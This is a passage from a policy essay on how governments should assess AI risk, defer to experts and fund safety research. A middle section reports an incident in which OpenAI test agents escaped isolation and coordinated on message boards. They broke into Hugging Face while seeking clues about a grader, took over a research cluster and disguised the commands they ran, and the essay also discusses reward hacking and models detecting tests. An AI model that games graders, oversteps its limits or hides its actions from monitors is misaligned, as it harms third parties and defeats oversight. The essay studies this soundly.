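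The European Union's scientific panel has a narrower job and more direct power. The European Commission selects its experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office, which may then investigate. They can send an alert about a particular model even if they disagree about the chance of extinction.

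The US president appoints a council of advisers on science and technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The council has been asked to report on the risks of AI. Its members know the industry well, but some run companies whose profits depend on what the report concludes. Any such report would be more credible if people without that financial interest reviewed it and the council published their objections.

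| Body | Who chooses the experts | Main output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Review of the evidence, without policy recommendations | Readers cannot see who disagrees with what |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Annual summary report | American opposition |
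| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Advice, and alerts about particular models | Covers only risks within the EU's remit |
| US president's council | The president | Reports to the president | Some members run AI or chip companies |

Experts can also agree without an official body. In September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) and others. Agreement between academics and people at two competing companies is more credible than the same statement from one company. But co-authors choose each other, and Hinton, Bengio and Clark had all warned about advanced AI before. A joint paper cannot show how many equally qualified researchers would have refused to sign it.

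#### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to organise a more systematic process, modelled on the IPCC. Anyone could nominate experts, and the organisers would choose among them for expertise and for balance across disciplines, institutions and regions. Working groups would meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they failed to agree, they would describe the uncertainty in standard terms and publish dissenters' objections. This would fix the main weakness of the International AI Safety Report.

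NeurIPS has some advantages as a host. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and it already has an online system for reviewing papers. It is also less exposed to politics than the international AI summits. At the first summit, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity as a whole. Her successor, JD Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules, like those the conference uses when reviewing papers, could manage the industry's influence.

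A larger problem is that most people at NeurIPS are computer scientists. They can judge whether a test of a model is sound, but assessing a claim about biological weapons also requires biologists, and assessing one about unemployment requires economists. The WHO and the organisers at Asilomar both went wrong partly because they left out a relevant discipline. The AI Impacts surveys, which draw heavily on NeurIPS authors, also suggest that a working group on the probability of extinction would make little progress. A group on how to detect when a model recognises a test would have a better chance of making progress.

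Bommasani also warns that having several consensus processes may do harm, because such processes are meant to produce one collective view. If the UN panel, the EU panel and NeurIPS published conflicting statements, each government could pick the one that suited it. The three bodies could reduce that risk by dividing up the questions. For instance, NeurIPS could assess test methods and the UN panel could use NeurIPS's findings.

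## How does AI differ from the earlier cases?

The chemistry of acid rain did not change during NAPAP's ten years of research, but an AI model may be obsolete before research on it is published. This is the most common reason for doubting that governments can learn much about AI from earlier research programmes and expert bodies. Other reasons include that companies decide who may examine their models and that a model can detect when it is being tested. Most of these differences are real, but each weakens some historical lessons much more than others.

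### Speed

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

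Over a three-year grant, the horizon would double about five times at the slower rate, a 35-fold increase, and nine times at the faster rate, a 512-fold increase. At the faster rate, a researcher who began by studying systems that could do an hour's work would finish the grant when systems could do three months' work.

The figure of 512 should not be taken literally. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

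METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, and slower growth at an 80% success rate. He seems to be right that the horizons are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October. But growth at lower success rates was fast. The agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so by this measure the task length at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

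The pace may also be increasing, because companies now use AI to build AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

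The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, allowing for that reduces the figure to about 1.4. METR acknowledged that the index might exaggerate real improvement and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimate that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

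A small experiment avoids the problem of self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants an older or a newer Anthropic model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so it provides little evidence about how fast a whole company works.

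The speed of AI development weakens the case for slow, regular assessment, such as the four-yearly reports that served the ozone treaty well. It matters less for research grants, because problems can outlast the models that have them. About ten years ago, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race. This is an example of "reward hacking", in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Modern agents still cheat on their tasks. A three-year grant is much better suited to finding out why training produces cheating, an explanation that could be useful for years, than to measuring how often a particular model cheats, a result that may be out of date within months.

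### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, reward hacking caused harm outside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and some of them, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
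|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a server that supplies software packages |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the server. One OpenAI team notices, but the leaders who deal with the server's failure in July do not know how much the agents are communicating |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing, and the agents set up a new message board |
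| 10–11 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords exposed online, then use unknown flaws to run their own code on its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which by then control one of its own research clusters |

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

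In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without breaking into anything. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

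Earlier evidence of such behaviour came mostly from staged experiments, like the one in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. In the break-in, agents escaped a real test environment, cooperated across separate tasks and attacked an uninvolved company. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

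The risk that testing itself causes harm has also become real. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual safeguards to find out how dangerous they were, and the test caused some of the harm that such tests are supposed to prevent. Opponents of gain-of-function research fear that experiments with altered viruses could do the same.

The rate of such behaviour depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time might conclude that this behaviour was rare and miss how easily it spreads.

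The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. An internal research model that rarely gave up did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

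These details partly support LeCun, since better isolation and solvable tasks might have prevented the attack. They also support Hinton, because the agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws. The attack was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model. But OpenAI did not notice what the agents were doing until 11 days after the agents set up the second message board.

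Even the investigators' colleagues and readers disagree about what the attack means. One investigator called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, since companies want agents that try hard. The most helpful evidence is missing, because the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

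### Access

Astronomers can study an asteroid without anyone's permission, but Wijk and colleagues could investigate the break-in only because OpenAI invited them. The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But they could not question the model that did most of the damage, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

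METR does not accept payment for such work, though the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wanting to be invited back creates a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues admitted that knowing their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Anthropic gave METR more time and data, but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was published. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning. By contrast, Lewis's group could criticise the reactor study in detail because it could see how Rasmussen's team had reached its numbers.

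The history of Japan's Fifth Generation project suggested that evaluators should have no stake in the result. That is not enough for AI, because an independent evaluator may still see only what the company chooses to show.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR's position with that of bank examiners, who have much stronger guarantees of independence. This difference comes from law more than from technology. Governments could give AI evaluators similar powers, as they have done for inspectors of nuclear plants and drug factories.

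Voluntary access has also produced findings that companies did not want. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In August, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold it had set for stronger precautions. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's data. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

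### Systems that react to being tested

Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, so a test can hide a danger or exaggerate it. The usual worry is that the model will behave well during the test. In July, the agents detected that they were in a test and behaved worse, because they were trying to satisfy a grader they had partly imagined.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents' target was the automated grader, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

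Investigators could judge those motives because the agents had not altered their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why, but thought one reason might be that OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warned that punishing suspicious reasoning could destroy this source of evidence.

The agents' reasoning is already difficult to read. Much of it is in clipped phrases such as "Need respect JAN hold", and the investigators could not always tell what a passage meant. They relied on AI classifiers to search the transcripts, and these missed some tampering, including by the agent that had started the message board. OpenAI later used monitors it had improved with hindsight to find that its agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run. Nobody had connected these warning signs in time, although they were in the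 record.

Test gaming predates AI. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators can similarly compare how a model behaves in tests and in real use, if companies give them the records. One difference is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose and could explain it. Nobody at OpenAI designed the agents' tampering, so researchers have to work out where it came from.

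### AI as a safety researcher

Earlier programmes depended on skilled people, who were scarce, and the engineers ICOT trained may have been its most lasting achievement. If AI can do safety research, a government could overcome the shortage of senior researchers by buying computing time. The investigation of the break-in shows the promise and limits of this approach. Three people could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". The results depended on the instructions these agents were given. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents under investigation had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

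AI is weaker at deciding what to study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included a task to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

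AI does best where a computer can quickly check the answer, and alignment research often has no such check. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 research results, of which 50 are sound. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones, so they accept 45 sound results and 95 unsound ones. Only 32% of the accepted results are sound, and producing ten times as many results would not change that percentage. If better checking reduced the share of unsound results accepted to 1%, 83% of the accepted results would be sound.

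AI reviewers could do some of the checking, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. The jury theorem relies on voters making independent errors, so a thousand copies may add little to the verdict of one. For now, automation probably makes skilled human reviewers more valuable. It could still greatly increase research where checking is easy, such as finding planted flaws, but it may speed up work on more capable models by at least as much.

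### Many kinds of harm

NASA's search dealt with one kind of danger and Warp Speed with one disease, but frontier AI can contribute to very different harms. In November, Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. An expert on epidemics could help assess the first danger but would have no special knowledge of the second. After its mistakes over airborne Covid-19, WHO could consult more aerosol scientists, whereas an AI panel might not know which discipline it lacked until something went wrong.

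But electricity is general-purpose too, and no single body of experts oversees all its risks. Building inspectors deal with wiring, while other specialists protect the power grid. Governments can divide AI risks in a similar way, as the British government is doing with its biosecurity laboratory and cyber programmes. The break-in involved problems that computer security experts understand well, such as a shared server and exposed passwords. Dividing risks by field works less well for loss of control, because an agent that evades its restrictions could cause harm in any field where people use it.

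### Rivalry between states

Countries shared research on the ozone layer partly because none of them expected a military advantage from better refrigeration. AI has obvious military and commercial value, and a discovery that makes a model more controllable may also make it more useful to a rival. A government could therefore keep findings secret for the same reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rivalry makes it harder to copy the Montreal Protocol, in which governments tightened limits together as the evidence improved.

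Rivals have still cooperated on research that served both sides. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries set up an institute where their scientists could work on shared problems. Researchers there later built the RAINS model. The Soviet Union also signed the 1985 European treaty on sulphur. Research on acid rain had little military value, so the precedent is limited, but many findings about AI safety are not very sensitive either. OpenAI's published account of how its agents escaped could help developers in any country secure their tests without showing them how to build a better model.

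### What is not new

Secrecy, experts with a stake in the outcome and missing base rates make AI hard to assess, as they did earlier dangers. Drug companies and chemical manufacturers also guarded their data, and governments eventually required them to give regulators much of it.

The people who judge AI risks often depend on the companies they study or on each other, much as ICOT's evaluators worked in the field that its project had supported. Mother Jones describes the groups most worried about extreme risks as "a small world". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the break-in with METR, and according to Rodriguez he later said that METR's report on Anthropic had shifted his views a lot towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years. An official who treated his opinion and METR's report as two independent warnings would count some of the same evidence twice. Anthropic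 also had a financial interest, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining its data.

Rasmussen's team had no record of severe accidents at commercial reactors from which to calculate a rate. AI evaluators now have a growing list of smaller incidents but often don't know how many tasks produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites a report of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The rate would be about one in 230 if those cases came from 10,000 tasks, but about one in 23 million if they came from a billion. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how many tasks their agents attempt and how many of those they check for misbehaviour.

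## How far should a government defer, and how should it fund research meanwhile?

Even if companies published those figures, a minister would still have to decide whose interpretation to act on. Deferring to an expert means acting on the expert's judgement when it differs from one's own. A health minister might defer to a virologist on how a virus spreads but not on whether to close schools. Advice about AI similarly mixes claims about what systems do now, what will happen next, what a remedy would achieve and how much risk is worth taking. A government should not give all these claims the same weight.

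### Four kinds of advice

Measurements deserve the most deference. If AISI and an outside laboratory both find that a model can break into a simulated network in a third of its attempts, a minister has no good reason to prefer a hunch. But people rarely report a measurement without also interpreting it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare views with the members of the AI Futures Project who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides thought AI systems might outscore the best humans on the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider the benchmarks poor guides to performance in real jobs, while the *AI 2027* writers treat some of them as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. An official can accept a well-measured score and still ask for separate evidence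 of what it predicts.

A government should defer only partly to forecasts. Between April and November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors pushed back their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. One moved from 2028 to 2030, another from 2031 to 2035, and the third from 2031 to 2033. A minister can treat such dates as a range and check whether any decision depends on where in that range the date falls.

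Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve no weight, but a distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests a use for them. When astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth, it was already either on course to hit or not, and further observations settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects decisions that people have yet to make, so observation cannot settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor liken catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid because research might show that the true risk is zero. If they are right, a disputed forecast is a reason to fund research into the risk. The analogy is imperfect because the danger from AI also depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

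AI specialists need help with remedies from people who know how laws and markets work. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill's threshold would have been out of date within months.

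The objection is that some remedies fail for reasons only a specialist would see. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Ministers should defer to specialists on the technical question of whether companies could shut down an agent that had copied itself to someone else's servers. They should defer much less on how companies, criminals and other countries would respond to the law.

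Experts deserve no special deference on how much risk is acceptable, such as whether faster medical progress justifies a 1% chance of disaster. A critic could reply that elected politicians answer only to their own voters, while an AI disaster could also harm foreigners and children. If governments decline to choose, company executives will choose for everyone. Both points are good reasons to involve more people in the decision, but not to give it to computer scientists.

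How much agreement a government needs also depends on what it wants to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They contrast licences for AI models with more funding for defences. Taxpayers who reject the belief still have to pay for the defences, but they lose a little money rather than the right to build or publish something. A government can therefore fund research into a danger on weaker evidence than it would need to ban the activity that might cause it.

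### Choosing without an agreed probability

Suppose a government can choose no research programme, a moderate one or a crash programme. If the danger is real, no programme leads to a loss of 100. The moderate programme costs 5 and leaves a loss of 50, and the crash programme costs 20 and leaves a loss of 20. The government's regret is its total loss minus the smallest total loss it could have had in the same circumstances.

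| Programme | Total loss if the danger is real | Total loss if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Moderate | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| Crash | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A government that wants to minimise its expected loss needs to estimate p, the probability that the danger is real. The expected loss is 100p with no programme, 5 + 50p with the moderate programme and 20 + 20p with the crash programme. The moderate programme is best when p is between 10% and 50%, so two advisers who put p at 12% and 45% can both recommend it. If they put p at 5% and 60%, the first should recommend no programme and the second the crash programme.

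The precautionary principle is meant for cases where people cannot agree on p. Its weak form holds that a lack of certainty does not justify delaying sensible measures. This rules out waiting for proof but does not help the government choose between the moderate and crash programmes. The European Union's version, as Winter and Bullock describe it, also weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate, which makes it close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

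The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because every option, including inaction, creates some risk, so the principle, taken literally, forbids them all. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a loss of control but might also prevent the development of a system that would have stopped a pandemic, so the ban's supporters would have to prove it harmless too.

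Defenders can reply that they mean the principle only for catastrophes. Sunstein partly agrees. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, and that the principle can work as a kind of insurance. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, combined with close attention to costs and benefits.

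The invented example has the same problem. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible loss will choose the crash programme, where that loss is 40. But if it also considers that the danger could be real and the research could fail, the largest possible losses become 100 with no programme, 105 with the moderate one and 120 with the crash one, so it would choose no programme.

Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, avoids this reversal. If the research fails, the regrets are 0, 5 and 20, so the largest regrets in the table do not change and the moderate programme remains the best choice. A government can reach this answer without agreeing on a probability.

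However, the answer depends heavily on the other numbers. If the loss without a programme is 120, and each programme still removes the same share of it, the moderate programme's largest regret rises to 21 and the rule favours the crash programme. If the loss stays at 100, the rule also favours the crash programme when that programme costs less than 17.5. The expected-value answer is more stable. With a loss of 120, the moderate programme is still best when p is between about 8% and 42%.

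Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which programme minimax regret recommends. Suppose someone proposes a ban that would cost 30 and remove the danger completely. If the danger is real, the smallest possible loss falls from 40 to 30, so the moderate programme's largest regret rises to 25. The ban's is 30 and the crash programme's is still 20. The rule now favours the crash programme, although there is no new evidence about the danger. It would also recommend a programme against a danger that had a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Minimax regret is a useful check when ministers cannot agree on a probability, but they still have good reason to keep trying to estimate one.

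### Three rival policies

Bengio and others who fear a catastrophe want governments to act early and on a large scale. Their best argument is that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence may start too late. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. This camp also thinks the possible loss is far larger than the cost of any programme. If the loss in the example is 1,000 instead of 100, the crash programme has the lowest expected loss whenever the danger is more than 5% likely.

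Many of them want restrictions as well as research. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Winter and Bullock oppose such restrictions for now, but want governments to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They argue that even a measure with a 5% chance of helping would be worth the money. But that argument would justify almost any project with a small chance of success, and funding a poor project can take scarce researchers away from a better one.

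Narayanan and Kapoor would start with resilience, which they think governments can build without estimating the chance of catastrophe. They favour "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more expertise in government. They reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such limits could delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months, because openly available models are that close behind the best ones.

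Research funding is one of the few areas where Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise works. They complain that safety researchers concentrate on what models could do and know surprisingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research to fill such gaps.

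Resilience requires many agencies, legislators and companies to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this. Some of their other proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI 2027* doubts that controls of this kind would hold against systems much more capable than people.

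The third policy is to keep the government's role small. Supporters say that officials predict technology badly, that their mistakes are hard to undo, and that paperwork favours big companies over new ones. Winter and Bullock, who do not share this position, accept that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people burned more polluting fuels instead. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* warns that if the government owned shares in AI companies, political favour could matter as much as technical merit. Large research grants could create a milder version of the same problem.

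Even so, some opponents of heavy regulation would give the government more money for testing. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models but said it could give the federal testing centre more authority and funding. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by a free-market think tank, says the centre needs more capacity. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discusses the tension between the case against broad advance regulation and hard-to-dismiss risks in hacking and biology.

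The three camps could therefore agree, for different reasons, to fund government testing for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, shared test methods, and better data on incidents. Those who fear catastrophe want earlier warning, Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence from real use, and opponents of heavy regulation can hope that informed officials will make fewer clumsy rules. Not everyone in the third camp would agree. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes a larger role for the state, although it argues specifically against a publicly developed AI model.

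Alignment research has narrower support. People who think companies will make their products reliable anyway have less reason to fund it. Still, in the Asterisk essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors all agree that alignment is unsolved and worth investing in, but that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They list work on reading models' reasoning, examining their internal components, supervising very capable systems and understanding how training carries over to new situations. A handful of authors cannot speak for everyone who shares their views, but their agreement is informative because they disagree sharply about the future.

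### Budgets that respond to evidence

A government can start small and state in advance what would make it expand or close a programme. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules for regulation, which take effect only when a stated event occurs, and a budget can work the same way. Suppose the government in the example begins with the moderate programme and learns early enough whether the danger is real that it can still match the crash programme's results by spending another 15. Its total loss is 40 if the danger is real and 5 if it is not, so its largest regret is 5. Starting with the moderate programme also has a lower expected loss than starting the crash programme immediately, unless the danger is certain.

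A staged budget works only if later money is still effective. If delay raises the loss remaining after the expanded programme from 20 to 30, starting the crash programme at once is better when the danger is more than 60% likely. People who want a crash programme often believe both that the danger is likely and that waiting would miss the best chance to reduce it, so a staged budget will not satisfy all of them.

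The US testing centre would be a good place to try this. Nobody yet knows how much money it will need, so Congress could authorise $20 million a year and schedule increases as companies release more models that need testing. The right amount also depends on the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that, under one proposal for compulsory testing, a developer could release its model anyway if the centre missed a deadline, so the rule would bind developers only if the centre had enough staff to test on time. Congress should not link the increases to missed deadlines, because that would reward the centre for being slow.

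Stages should also vary in length. O'Brien and colleagues recommend grants of under $10 million in the first two years for independent tests, oversight tools and simulated environments where many agents interact, followed by larger programmes on infrastructure security over two to five years. More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, their respondents had given a high ranking to research on interactions between agents. Closing a security programme after two years would probably be a mistake, but it might be right to stop funding a new test if independent teams could not get it to work in that time.

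The main drawback of funding research in stages is uncertainty. Good senior researchers may refuse a job that could disappear at the next review, and managers may choose easy targets to keep their money. The evidence for staging is indirect. Small early grants helped American energy firms more than larger later ones did, and a planned review might have limited the damage from the swine flu campaign. But reviews help only if someone is willing to act on them. Japan's Fifth Generation project had staged budgets and still built specialised machines that the market had overtaken.

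### Paying for rivals and sceptics

Funding several approaches to alignment protects a programme only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose three approaches each have a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If all three need models' written reasoning to remain readable, and there is only a 50% chance that it will, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%, even though each still has a 20% chance overall. Each approach also needs some of the few people able to lead it. Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence that funding several approaches at once can work, but its managers could use clinical trials to decide which vaccines to drop.

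Funders can also pay people to check results and try to prove them wrong. In the previous section's example, only 45 of the 140 research results that reviewers accepted were sound. If a second team independently repeated all 140, and confirmed 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, about 81% of the confirmed results would be sound, up from 32%. But the funder would have to pay for 140 repeated studies, and many researchers prefer new work. In 2015, psychologists who had repeated 100 published experiments reported that only about 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results. This is good evidence that checking finds problems, but not that it improves government decisions.

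Sceptics will contribute more if they help design the research. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree agree on a method before they see the results. The Asterisk essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none, though they still disagreed wildly about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exercise was better at locating disagreements than at resolving them. Such projects are slow, and they attract people already willing to talk to their opponents. They are more useful for choosing the next experiment than for reaching a consensus.

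### Recording disagreement and keeping score

An expert body can publish its minority opinions. According to Bommasani, the IPCC may describe alternative interpretations in its reports and attaches dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. Publishing them would let a minister see whether "unlikely" means that everyone puts the risk at 1% or that a few people put it at 40%. But a lone dissenter may get as much attention as the majority.

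There is little direct evidence that published dissent improves decisions. Reviewers questioned a claim about Himalayan glaciers, but the IPCC included it in its 2007 report anyway. An expert body could require its authors to answer each serious objection in writing, and ask dissenters what evidence would change their minds. Both requirements would slow reports down, which matters in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

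Experts can also make forecasts that others can score. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025, with the outcome counted as 1, superforecasters who gave it a 2.3% chance would score 0.95, specialists who said 8.6% would score 0.84, and anyone who said 50% would score 0.25.

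This method rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying it is impossible. A funder could ask every applicant to predict what their project will find, then compare the predictions with the results. Tetlock's later work supports the idea that some people forecast consistently better than others. But applicants may choose easy questions, and in the 2022 tournament, success on short-term questions had no clear relationship with estimates of long-term risk. Scores are therefore more useful for deciding whose advice to take on next year's budget than for estimating the chance of extinction.

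### Rights of access and publication

More research money will achieve little if companies can refuse to let researchers examine their models. In June 2026, President Trump created a federal process for reviewing frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing to be insufficient as openness becomes more expensive for companies. One solution is to legally require companies to give approved evaluators access. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, and by November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

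Reporting need not be very expensive. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Letting outsiders test a model costs much more, because the company has to provide staff time and computing power and protect its secrets.

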